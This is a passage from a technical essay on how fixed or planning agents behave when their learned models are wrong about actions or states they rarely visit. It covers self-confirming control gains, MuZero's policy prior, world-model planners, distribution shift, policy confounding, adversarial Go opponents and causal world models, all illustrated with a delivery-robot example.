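An impatient agent never tries a good option that it underrates. A patient one may try it and learn quickly, because the informative option is also the better one. In the last row, the average loss per step is about 0.03 in the self-confirming case and 0.26 in the Lucas case. But in the fourth row the agent is so pessimistic that it doesn't try the option even when it is patient, and it loses the full 0.5 at every step. So for an agent that can still experiment, underrating an untried option doesn't always lead to the larger loss. A fixed policy that never tries the new option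 is in the same position as the agents with zeros in the table, however patient its designers are.

Fudenberg and Levine cite their earlier finding that patient players experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what happens one step off the path, but may not correct those about what happens two or more steps off it.

### A controller with a wrong model and a perfect forecast

The robot's model was wrong about whole corridors that it never entered. A controller can have the same problem even if it visits every state. Suppose it tries to keep a quantity $x$ near zero by applying a correction $u$, and the true dynamics are

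$$x'=x+u+w,$$

where $x'$ is the next value and $w$ is random noise that averages zero. The controller sets $u=-kx$, so a larger gain $k$ means a stronger reaction. Each step costs $(x')^2+u^2$. The noise adds the same amount to the expected cost whatever the gain, so we can leave it out. The cost per unit of $x^2$ is then $(1-k)^2+k^2$, which is lowest at $k=1/2$, where it equals 0.5.

Now suppose the controller has learned the model $x'=0.833x+0.5u+w$, where 0.833 stands for 5/6. Under this model, the cost is $(0.833-0.5k)^2+k^2$, which is lowest at $k=1/3$. At that gain the model predicts that, apart from noise, $x$ will shrink to $0.833-0.5/3=2/3$ of its current value. The real system shrinks it by the same factor, $1-1/3=2/3$, so the model exactly predicts the controlled system's behaviour and its cost of $4/9+1/9=0.556$. But this cost is 11% above the true optimum, which is at $k=1/2$.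 Evaluating $k=1/2$ in the model doesn't reveal the improvement, because the model predicts a higher cost there, 0.590.

The error is undetectable in the data because $u$ is always $-x/3$, so the effect of $u$ cannot be separated from the effect of $x$. The path includes every value of $x$ but only one action for each, so every other action is off-path.

Every gain $k$ between 0 and 1, not just $k=1/3$, is self-confirming under some model. A model with coefficients $a$ on $x$ and $b$ on $u$ forecasts the controlled system correctly if $a-bk=1-k$, and $k$ is optimal under that model if $b(a-bk)=k$. Together these conditions give $b=k/(1-k)$, and the first then determines $a$.

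| Gain $k$ | Model's coefficient on $x$ | Model's coefficient on $u$ | Forecast cost and real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.111 | 0.820 |
| 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.556 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2/3 | 1.667 | 2 | 0.556 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 0.820 |

In the first row, the model predicts that corrections will have almost no effect, so the controller barely reacts. In the last row, the model predicts that $x$ will grow eightfold if left alone, so the controller overreacts. This keeps $x$ small, as the model also predicted.

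### What a controller can learn from its own data

Control engineers call this the closed-loop identification problem. It arises under certainty equivalence, where a controller repeatedly estimates a model from its own data and acts as if the latest estimate were true.

In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) studied a controller for a system that moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the action. The controller has a finite list of candidate models, including the true one, and a control law for each. At every step it picks the model that makes the observed data most likely and applies that model's law. They proved that the estimate converges to a model that gives the correct transition probabilities under its own control law. The theorem does not guarantee that the model is correct for actions that law does not take.

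The result also bears on current world models. Agents such as DreamerV3, a widely used system that learns to play video games, fit a model to real data and train their policy inside that model. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) liken this separation to certainty equivalence and warn that the model and policy can settle into a consistent but suboptimal combination.

Many wrong models recommend the right gain, $k=1/2$, but the controller may not be able to settle on one of them. Polderman's *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control* (1986) considers linear systems with quadratic costs, including a cost on control. It shows that, in discrete time, only the true model both recommends the optimal control law and correctly predicts the system under that law, provided the matrix that multiplies the state is invertible (in one dimension,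 if the coefficient on $x$ isn't zero).

So in these systems, any wrong model that agrees with the controller's own data leads to a suboptimal law. Polderman's result is for an infinite horizon and the example above is for a single step, but the table follows the same pattern, with the right gain appearing only in the row with the right model.

### When a wrong model does no harm

The trap in the example depends on the penalty on $u$. Without it, the controller only has to keep $x'$ small, and the model's best gain is $k=a/b$, which makes the predicted $x'$ zero apart from noise. The real $x'$ is $(1-k)x$ plus noise, so the data match the prediction only if $k=1$, which is the optimal gain for the real system.

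A model with $a=b=5$ is badly wrong about both coefficients, but it recommends the right gain because only their ratio matters. (The argument does assume that $b$ isn't zero. If the model gives the control no effect at all, every gain looks equally good.)

Engineers had noticed this behaviour in practice. In *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, Åström and Wittenmark (1973) analysed a regulator that estimates its model by least squares and is designed to minimise the variance of the output, with no penalty on control effort. They proved that if the estimates converge, the regulator arrives at the minimum-variance control law for the true system, even though the estimates may be biased.

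Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, works through a simple case:

$$y(t+1)=-a\,y(t)+b\,u(t)+e(t+1)+c\,e(t).$$

Here $y$ is the output, $e$ is a fresh random shock at each step, and a fraction $c$ of each shock carries over to the next step. The regulator's model omits the carry-over and has one coefficient to estimate, which the regulator uses as its gain. If $b=1$, the true value of that coefficient is $a$, but the estimate converges to $a-c$, which is the gain that minimises the variance of the real output. By 1975, engineers had used self-tuning regulators on paper machines and an ore crusher, and one had steered a supertanker for more than a year.

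Kumar (1984), in *Will self-tuning occur for general cost criteria?*, argued that this fortunate result does not generally extend to other goals. When the cost includes the control input, the regulator will not usually reach the optimum, although it can if the system has a long enough delay.

In *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) call a model error invisible if data collected under the optimal controller cannot reveal it, and harmless if small errors of that kind do not appreciably raise the cost of the controller computed from the model. If every invisible error is harmless, a controller that explores briefly and then acts as if its estimates were correct has an expected total excess cost that grows no faster than $\log^2 T$ over $T$ steps. Otherwise, no method can guarantee growth slower than $\sqrt T$ across all similar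 systems. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, $\log^2 T$ is about 190 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. Whether an off-path error does harm therefore depends on the goal as well as on the model.

### Optimism as a remedy

None of the self-confirming models in the table forecasts a cost below 0.5, the true optimum. Campi and Kumar (1998) explain why in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*. The model's forecast for its own gain equals the real cost of that gain, and no gain can cost less than the optimum. A wrong model that is consistent with the data can therefore overestimate the lowest achievable cost but never underestimate it.

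Campi and Kumar correct for this by biasing the estimate the other way. Ordinary least squares picks the model with the smallest squared prediction errors. They add a term that penalises models with a high optimal cost, so if two models fit the data about equally well, the method picks the one with the lower optimal cost. The weight on this term grows without limit, which rules out overly pessimistic models in the long run, but more slowly than $\log t$, so the term doesn't override the data. They prove that the resulting controller achieves the optimal long-run cost in linear systems with Gaussian noise, provided the unknown coefficients lie within known bounds.

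In the example, a model with coefficients 1.333 and 2 fits the data collected at $k=1/3$ as well as the original model does, since $1.333-2/3=2/3$. Under this model, the best choice is $k=0.533$, with a predicted cost of 0.356. That cost is too low because the model predicts that $x$ will shrink to 0.267 of its value, but $x$ actually shrinks only to 0.467. The prediction error gives the controller the information it lacked about the effect of $u$.

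Mete and colleagues applied the same idea to neural world models by adding a training term that pushes imagined transitions towards higher rewards. On Atari100K, a video game benchmark that allows little practice, their version of DreamerV3 averaged 153% on a scale where 100% is human performance, compared with 97% for the original. On Private Eye, a game with sparse rewards, it earned nearly twice the original's return after 40 million samples.

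Trying a bad option in a video game does little harm. If an optimistic model led the delivery robot to take the ramp, that trip would earn 26 less than a trip down the left corridor. Each trip down the right corridor earns 4 more than going left, so the robot would need seven of them to make up the loss, and it could make them only if it survived the ramp.

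## What if the fixed agent still plans with the model?

Suppose the delivery robot keeps its model and uses it on every trip to choose the option with the highest modelled payoff. Nobody updates the model any more, so this policy is as fixed as a reactive one. But unlike with a reactive policy, editing the model's entry for an option the robot has never taken can change what the robot does.

| Change to the model | Robot's choice | Real payoff per trip |
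|---|---|---|
| None | Left corridor | 6 |
| Ramp raised from 1 to 5 | Left corridor | 6 |
| Ramp raised from 1 to 7 | Ramp | −20 |
| Right corridor corrected from 2 to 10 | Right corridor | 10 |

In the second row, the model overestimates the ramp by 25, but the robot still takes the left corridor because it looks better. If the overestimate were 27, the robot would go up the ramp. Because the model is frozen, the −20 the robot gets there wouldn't correct the estimate, so the robot would go up the ramp every time. It would never visit the right corridor, which the model underestimates.

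We could write down the planner's choice in every state and treat the list as a reactive policy. Errors in states the robot never visits would still not change its reward, but they help determine which states it visits. Checking the model along an earlier policy's path therefore doesn't cover the path the planner takes.

### One decision, step by step

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, describe a typical planner, the one used with DINO-WM, a world model for robot tasks. DINO-WM first encodes the camera image as a latent state, a compact list of numbers. The planner then draws 300 candidate action sequences at random, and the model predicts the latent state each would lead to. The planner scores each candidate by the distance between that prediction and the encoding of a goal image. It keeps the 30 with the smallest distances and draws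 300 new candidates around them. This procedure, called the cross-entropy method, runs for 30 rounds, so the model predicts the outcomes of 9,000 candidates for each plan executed. The planner then executes the resulting plan, takes a new image and plans again.

Picking the best of many noisy scores favours candidates whose errors happen to be flattering. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can lower the predicted cost while moving away from the training data, though not every optimised plan does so. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, estimate the size of the effect. If $N$ candidates are about equally good in reality and their scores have independent Gaussian errors of typical size $\sigma$, the winner looks better than it is by about

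$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

For 9,000 candidates that is about $4.3\,\sigma$. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that the candidates are chosen in advance, while the cross-entropy method keeps moving its samples towards whatever scores well.

### MuZero away from its own habits

The most detailed study of these errors concerns MuZero, a program that reached superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model. The model predicts rewards and two quantities that guide the search: the value of a state, and the policy prior, which is a network's estimate of which actions the search will favour. It does not predict what the board or screen will look like.

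In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They sampled states the agents visited and, from each one, tried every possible action sequence of eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. For each sequence, they compared the total discounted reward the model predicted with the total from the real game.

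The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern held in all three games and seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied. Even for the agent's own policy, the predictions were accurate only over short horizons, as expected from compounding error.

He et al. also saved each agent at several points in its training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Models were most accurate for the policy from the same training step. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models had large errors when evaluating later, better policies. A planner can't find a better policy by searching harder if the model's estimates don't rank that policy higher. This also limits how far one can update a policy using an old model.

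### How the policy prior protects the search

MuZero's search runs many simulations from the current state. At each step of a simulation it takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi_{\theta}(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

Here $z$ is the latent state, $Q$ is the action's estimated value so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy prior. The factor $c$ starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. After the search, the agent favours the action the search tried most often.

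The prior strongly affects how soon the search tries other options. Suppose the delivery robot's search has so far tried only the left corridor, which has an estimated value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and untried options count as 0. If the prior gives the left corridor 97% and the other three options 1% each, the search first tries another option after about 1,600 simulations. With a uniform prior of 25% each, it takes about five. Under the first prior, a search that stops at 50 simulations would therefore never try the ramp, however high the model's estimate of its value.

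He and colleagues tested what happens without this guidance by making the prior uniform. They also replaced the learned values at the end of each simulation with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. The unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search with the true rules of the game. With the prior restored, planning with the same learned model beat the prior acting alone in Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but never did so in Breakout. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also confirmed that the prior kept the search on trajectories where the model's errors were smaller.

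This result supports both views of off-path errors. The errors were real, and a search that was free to reach them failed. But the complete agent seldom reaches them, because its prior imitates its own past choices, and its model is most accurate for those choices. The same prior can also stop the search from acting on a corrected model. If the model's entry for the right corridor were corrected to 10, a search with a 1% prior and 50 simulations would still go left.

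### How much does planning add?

If the prior mostly determines which actions the agent chooses, the agent should lose little by dropping the search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured this for MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the puzzle game Sokoban and Go on a small board. On a scale where a random policy is 0% and the full agent is 100%, agents that searched during training but not when tested had a median score of 90.3%. In a second experiment, removing the search from fully trained agents lowered performance by 7.4 percentage points. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), where search at test time was crucial.

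More search did not reliably help either. With 625 simulations per decision, compared with the usual 50 for most tasks, the median score was 4.7 points below the baseline. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior, performance collapsed. In Sokoban, even with five simulations, enough to try each action once, the agent performed substantially worse than with the prior alone.

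The collapse also occurred when the search used the real game instead of the learned model. The only learned part left was the value function, so errors in predicting the next state can't have been the cause. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function was more often wrong about states reached through unlikely actions. Off-path errors in the value function can therefore harm planning even if the model of the environment is perfect.

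Planning sometimes helps more than this. In the three games that He and colleagues studied, the full agent clearly outperformed its own prior throughout training. One explanation they offer for the earlier result is that the priors there had already converged on near-optimal play, leaving the search little to improve.

### Planners without a prior

Many planners for robot tasks have no learned policy to guide them. DINO-WM and the similar JEPA-WMs family instead rely on the distance to a goal image, so one might expect off-path errors to cause most of their failures.

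Failures often come from the search rather than the model. Yin and colleagues kept the models and how plans are scored fixed, and changed only how the planner draws candidate plans. These models predict the combined effect of five actions at once, and the new search draws one action per block of five instead of five independent ones. Over 1,188 episodes, failures fell from 135 to 61, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable with the same models. A perfect model doesn't guarantee success either. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) let a planner look five steps ahead in the real simulator, and success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, trace other failures to planners that score a plan by its final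 step but execute only the first part of it.

Jia and colleagues used tasks with a known solution to separate bad searches from bad predictions. After each failure, they used the model to score that solution. If it scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search had missed a plan that the model would have ranked first. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, this was true of 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures.

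On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, it was true of none of DINO-WM's 67 failures. The known solution has a real cost of zero, but the model's predicted cost was 0.58 for that solution and 0.32 for the planner's choices. The cost ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time when computed from real outcomes, but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when computed from predictions. A search four times larger found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43.

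Jia and colleagues solved more of 168 new Metaworld tasks without the model than with it. Averaging the 30 closest segments of human-made or scripted demonstrations solved 127 tasks, while letting the model choose among the same segments solved at most 87. Averaging depended on knowing where the robot's hand should end up, and without that information it solved only 13.

These comparisons involve different environments, so Jia and colleagues also degraded the model while leaving Push-T unchanged. They stored DINO-WM's predictor at progressively lower numerical precision. A search that started from demonstrations solved 86 of 96 new episodes at full precision and 6 at 4 bits. Averaging without the model solved 53 in both cases. On a separate set of tasks, the share of failures in which the model ranked a failing plan at least as high as the known solution rose from 22% to 91%.

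How the planner uses its best candidates also matters. Yin and colleagues compared two planners on 24 Push-T tasks, using the same model and holding each action for five steps. One planner used the cross-entropy method and executed the average of its best candidates. It solved 21 tasks, with only 0.7% of its moves outside the range of the training data, a median predicted cost of 0.075 and a median real cost of 0.081. The other used a different search method and executed its single best-scoring candidate. It solved 6 tasks, with 35.4% of its moves outside the training range, a predicted cost of 0.132 and a real cost of 0.535. Averaging the best candidates seems to offer some of the protection that MuZero gets from its prior.

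Alrasheed and colleagues used something closer to an actual prior, a robot policy that follows written instructions. At each step, the policy proposed eight action sequences, and a world model picked the one it predicted would come closest to a nearby subgoal taken from an expert's run. Success over 16 tasks rose from 65% for the policy alone to 77% with the world model. On tasks with new objects or motions, where the policy's proposals were poor, success was near zero with or without the world model.

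### Is the model accurate on the planner's own path?

The evidence so far suggests that a planner is safest near the behaviour that produced its data. But even there, its model may be less accurate than its success implies. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three systems on simple control tasks. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead using a learned policy and value function, LeWM plans with a model learned without rewards, and DreamerV3 acts reactively. They measured how well each model predicted its own future latent states on data from random actions and then on data from the system's own controller.

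Accuracy was equal or lower on the controller's own data in every case except LeWM working from images on Reacher, a task with a two-link arm. This may not contradict the MuZero results, because accuracy was measured by $R^2$, the share of variation that the model predicts, and a controller that keeps a pole upright produces little variation. An average squared error of 1 gives an $R^2$ of 0.9 when the variance is 10, but only 0.5 when it is 2. A lower $R^2$ therefore doesn't show that the errors were larger on the controller's path.

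Good control is possible with poor long-range predictions. Working from images, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 earned high rewards even though their predictions 30 steps ahead were inaccurate on their own paths. To find out what compensated for these errors, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's learned rewards, values and policy, and planned with its frozen dynamics alone, scoring plans by their predicted distance from a goal state. On two tasks that involve swinging up a pole, the planner had to look 20 to 50 steps ahead instead of three. Versions given the exact physical state still earned about 900 out of 1,000, but those working from images levelled off at about 550 on one task and 400 on the other, as errors built up over the longer predictions. On Reacher, where looking one step ahead is enough, both versions earned about 950.

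## What happens when the environment changes but the policy does not?

So far we have assumed that the robot's building stays the same. If the building changes, the same policy can lead the robot into places that used to be off its path.

Suppose building work diverts the robot up the ramp on one trip in ten, and the owner adds the diversion to the simulator. The forecast is now $0.9\times 6+0.1\times 1=5.5$ per trip, but the real average is $0.9\times 6+0.1\times(-20)=3.4$. The ramp's residual is still −21, but its occupancy has risen from zero to 0.1, so the forecast is too high by $0.1\times 21=2.1$.

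The simulation identity covers all such cases if we measure everything real in the changed environment, marked here with primes, and start the forecast from the new starting states:

$$J'(\pi)-\widehat J(\pi)=\frac{\sum_{s,a}d'^{\pi}(s,a)\,\widehat b'^{\pi}(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

A change in starting states alters only the occupancies $d'$. A change in dynamics or rewards can also alter the residuals $\widehat b'$, so a forecast can fail after a shift even when no old error contributes. If a new carpet slows the robot and the left corridor's payoff falls from 6 to 4, the forecast is too high by 2, although the model was right about that corridor before the carpet arrived. Better data about the ramp would not have helped. This kind of failure is easier to notice because it occurs on every trip to the left.

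Other changes don't affect the robot's results. If the owner demolished the ramp, for example, both the robot's earnings and the forecast would stay at 6.

### How much time does the policy spend off its old path?

Suppose a shift knocks the policy off its old path with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the policy gets back with probability $\rho$ at each step it spends elsewhere. If it starts on the old path, its discounted share of time off that path, $x$, satisfies $x=\gamma[\varepsilon(1-x)+(1-\rho)x]$, so

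$$x=\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma\rho}.$$

The table gives this share for $\gamma=0.99$.

| Chance of leaving the old path, per step | Never gets back | Gets back in five steps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 4.5% |

Feedback can therefore keep the weight on old errors small, and it doesn't always need a correct model. The controller with a gain of 1/3 had the wrong model, but it still shrinks any disturbance by a third at each step, so only 13% of a sudden push remains after five steps.

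How well a learned policy returns to its usual path depends on how well it has learned to respond in places it seldom visits. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) tests how a learned driving simulator handles such situations. The researchers commanded a sideways drift of half a metre over 25 steps and then let the simulated car recover. On average over 1,500 runs, the car drifted less than commanded. A policy that practises recovery in this simulator may therefore get less practice with large drifts than its designers intended.

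### The stored fallback

Now suppose the left corridor is blocked one day in ten. The robot is purely reactive, but it learned its policy in the simulator, where its designers sometimes closed the left corridor for practice. Among the remaining options, the model scored going home at 3, the right corridor at 2 and the ramp at 1, so the robot learned a policy of going home when the left corridor is closed.

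| Response when the left corridor is blocked | Average real payoff per trip |
|---|---|
| Go home | $0.9\times 6+0.1\times 3=5.7$ |
| Take the right corridor | $0.9\times 6+0.1\times 10=6.4$ |
| Take the ramp | $0.9\times 6+0.1\times(-20)=3.4$ |

Because of the model's error about the right corridor, the robot earns 7 less on every trip it makes on a blocked day, or 0.7 less per trip on average. A robot trained in a fully correct model would go right every day and earn 10. The figure of 6.4 isolates the effect of the wrong fallback. Correcting the model at this point would change a decision-time planner's behavior but not this robot's, because the mistake is now in the policy, which the owner would have to retrain.

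The robot's experience doesn't reveal the mistake either, because on blocked days the model predicts 3 for going home and the robot gets 3. If the owner adds the blockages to the simulator, the simulator forecasts an average of exactly 5.7, and the robot has moved from one self-confirming equilibrium to another.

A blockage also makes some previously harmless overestimates harmful. If the robot had trained with the ramp rated at 5, it would fall back on the ramp, since 5 is higher than the 3 for going home, and its average would drop to 3.4.

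The harm from a bad fallback is limited by how often the robot needs it. On the other nine days the robot earns 6 a trip, as we would expect if off-path errors didn't matter. But designers can't avoid storing fallbacks, because a neural network produces some action in every state it receives, even one it wasn't trained for.

### Taxi directions with detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested such responses on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote taxi routes as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) to predict the next turn. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, another from 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, computed after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from 91 million random walks.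 None saw a map. Each model is a policy because it chooses turns, but it also has to represent the streets in some form to choose legal ones.

The models' routes were valid 96% to 99% of the time on new pairs of origins and destinations. Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each turn, there was a fixed probability that they would replace the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. The streets did not change. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

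| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average nearly 40 turns, so a 1% detour rate affects roughly a third of routes. About a third of that model's routes failed, which suggests that a single detour usually made a route fail.

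The random-walk model's training data contained far more wandering, which probably explains most of its advantage. It also had three times as many training routes as the noisy model and about 30 times as many as the shortest-route model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Its success also depended on the kind of detour. When the researchers forced the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, 51% of its routes were valid at the 75% detour rate, compared with 74% for random turns.

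Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the models had recovered a coherent street map. One test used pairs of partial routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 or less.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk model's internal activity and disagreed, concluding that it had a good map and was using it. From that activity, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections, compared with 12.7% of intersections for the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1% for the noisy one. When they edited the random-walk model's internal representation of its position, its next turn usually changed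 to suit the new location.

Most of the model's illegal turns occurred because its record of the taxi's position had become weak or noisy. The position signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Training barely covered such states. They made up 0.1% of the states on normal rides but 5.4% in a test with more distant destinations, and repeated detours also led to them. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct position signal, success on a detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

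They also found that the model can use feedback to correct errors about the taxi's position. Its internal representations of two intersections tend to be similar if the same turns are legal at both, so it can often still make a legal turn when it has mistaken the taxi's position. It can then recover the correct position from its record of recent turns.

A better map improved detour handling only slightly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposed training a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item in the sequence. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walk models of equal size, one of them trained this way. With the extra objective, the share of street connections they could read from the model rose from 82% to 95%, but success on the detour test rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.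 The choice of training routes made a much bigger difference. The models trained on shortest and noisy shortest routes succeeded on at most 0.2% of these tests.

### Habits that depend on the usual path

A policy can also lose a correct response that it once had. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this in a small maze with two goals. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of that colour, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step. The agent has a memory, and while it is still exploring it needs to remember the signal.

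Once the agent has settled on one route for green and another for purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because its location reveals which one it saw. A patch of ice added later makes the agent slide from one route to the other. Its location now suggests the wrong signal, and the agent can no longer choose the correct goal.

Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. While the agent follows its policy, arriving at the green goal always earns 1. If someone places the agent there, the reward depends on the signal. Writing $L$ for the location and $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ for setting it from outside,

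$$R^{\pi}(L=\text{green goal})=+1,\qquad R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(L=\text{green goal}))=\pm 1.$$

An agent's summary of its situation is confounded if the rewards or next states it predicts differ in this way. Suau and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a policy lets the agent manage with only some of the information it would need in general.

The researchers tested two standard learning methods in three small grid worlds, with ten training runs each. PPO learns only from data collected by its current policy. Its performance in the altered worlds improved at first and then declined as the policy settled on one path. DQN also learns from stored experience from earlier policies, and it performed optimally in both the original and the altered worlds. But when the researchers cut DQN's store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000 in the icy maze, it developed the same bad habit as PPO. Replacing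 a fifth of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze, but random actions were not enough in a world where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door.

These agents trained in the real maze, not a learned simulator, so an accurate simulator would not by itself guarantee a good fallback. During training, the policy must also keep encountering situations that call for a fallback. A simulator makes it easy to practice those situations, but the delivery robot practiced them and learned the wrong response because the simulated payoffs were wrong.

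Suau and colleagues leave open how common policy confounding is in realistic settings. *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites five earlier studies with evidence of it. In some of the cases Suau and colleagues review, agents had learned to rely on timers, their own posture or their previous actions instead of the features that mattered.

### An opponent trained to cause errors

Other agents are part of a policy's environment too, and they may adapt to the policy, as the peasant does in the Lucas critique. The board game Go provides an analogy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and trained an opponent solely to beat it, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it loses to human amateurs.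 It won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, so the error was in its learned evaluation of positions, not in a simulator. For most of the game, that evaluation typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original opponent, but after further training it won 47% of games against the defended version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences with KataGo or a similar program searching 65,536 positions per move. A newly trained opponent won 56% of games against a version with more practice on ring positions, 42% against one hardened over nine rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against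 one built on a different type of neural network. Correcting known errors protected the programs from opponents that didn't adapt. This is somewhat reassuring for the delivery robot, since a blocked corridor doesn't adapt to the robot's weaknesses, but less so for a policy that faces human or AI opponents.

### What does robustness to many shifts require?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to cope with a large enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes both how variables vary together and how changing one of them from outside affects the others.

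Their proof infers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the robot chooses between wet-weather and dry-weather tyres each morning, earning 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The floor is naturally wet with probability $p=0.2$. A cleaner also floods it on a random share $q$ of mornings, and the robot knows $q$ but can't see the floor before choosing. The floor is then wet with probability $q+(1-q)p$. An optimal robot switches to wet-weather tyres when this passes one half, which happens at

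$$q=\frac{0.5-0.2}{1-0.2}=0.375.$$

An observer who sees only the robot's choices at different values of $q$ can work backward to $p=0.2$. The robot's policy therefore contains this fact about the floor, even if no part of the robot stores it as a number.

If the robot is allowed a regret of up to 0.1, it may choose either type of tyre whenever the chance of a wet floor is between 0.45 and 0.55. It could then switch tyres at any $q$ from 0.3125 to 0.4375, so the observer can conclude only that $p$ is between 0.11 and 0.27.

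The theorem extends this to every variable that influences the agent's payoff, including those the agent doesn't observe, and to the causal links between them. If the agent chooses optimally under every shift, its policies determine the causal model exactly. If its regret is at most $\delta$, they determine an approximate model. The errors in this model are proportional to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, although it may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

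The result rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its payoff, just as the choice of tyres does not affect the floor.
- At least some changes in the environment change which decision is best.
- The agent has low regret under all "local interventions", which change a variable's value without reference to the other variables, and under all random mixtures of them.
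- The agent knows which shift has occurred. (An agent that copes without being told also qualifies, since it could ignore the information.)
- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

The first assumption excludes the delivery robot's choice of route, because the route affects the robot's payoff by changing its location. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, makes such an extension. *General agents contain world models* (2025) concerns agents that can pursue many goals, rather than agents that can cope with many environments.

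The third assumption is very demanding, but a much weaker one is enough for a policy that faces only a few shifts. If the left corridor's occasional closure is the only change the robot will face, its model just has to rank the right corridor above the other fallbacks. Suppose the model had estimated the right corridor's payoff at 4 instead of 2, still 6 below the true value. The robot would go left on ordinary days as before, but on blocked days it would go right, and it would average 6.4.

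## What happens when the policy is updated inside the old model?

Suppose the delivery robot has logged another thousand trips down the left corridor, and its owner wants a better policy. The owner retrains the model on those logs and then retrains the policy inside the model. The model still predicts 6 for the left corridor. But the same neural network parameters produce all four forecasts, and as training adjusts them, the forecast for the ramp drifts from 1 to 9. The drift doesn't affect the training loss, because the logs contain no trips up the ramp.

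With its old policy, the robot would keep earning a reward of 6 per trip. After the update, it takes the ramp, for which the model predicts 9, and gets −20.

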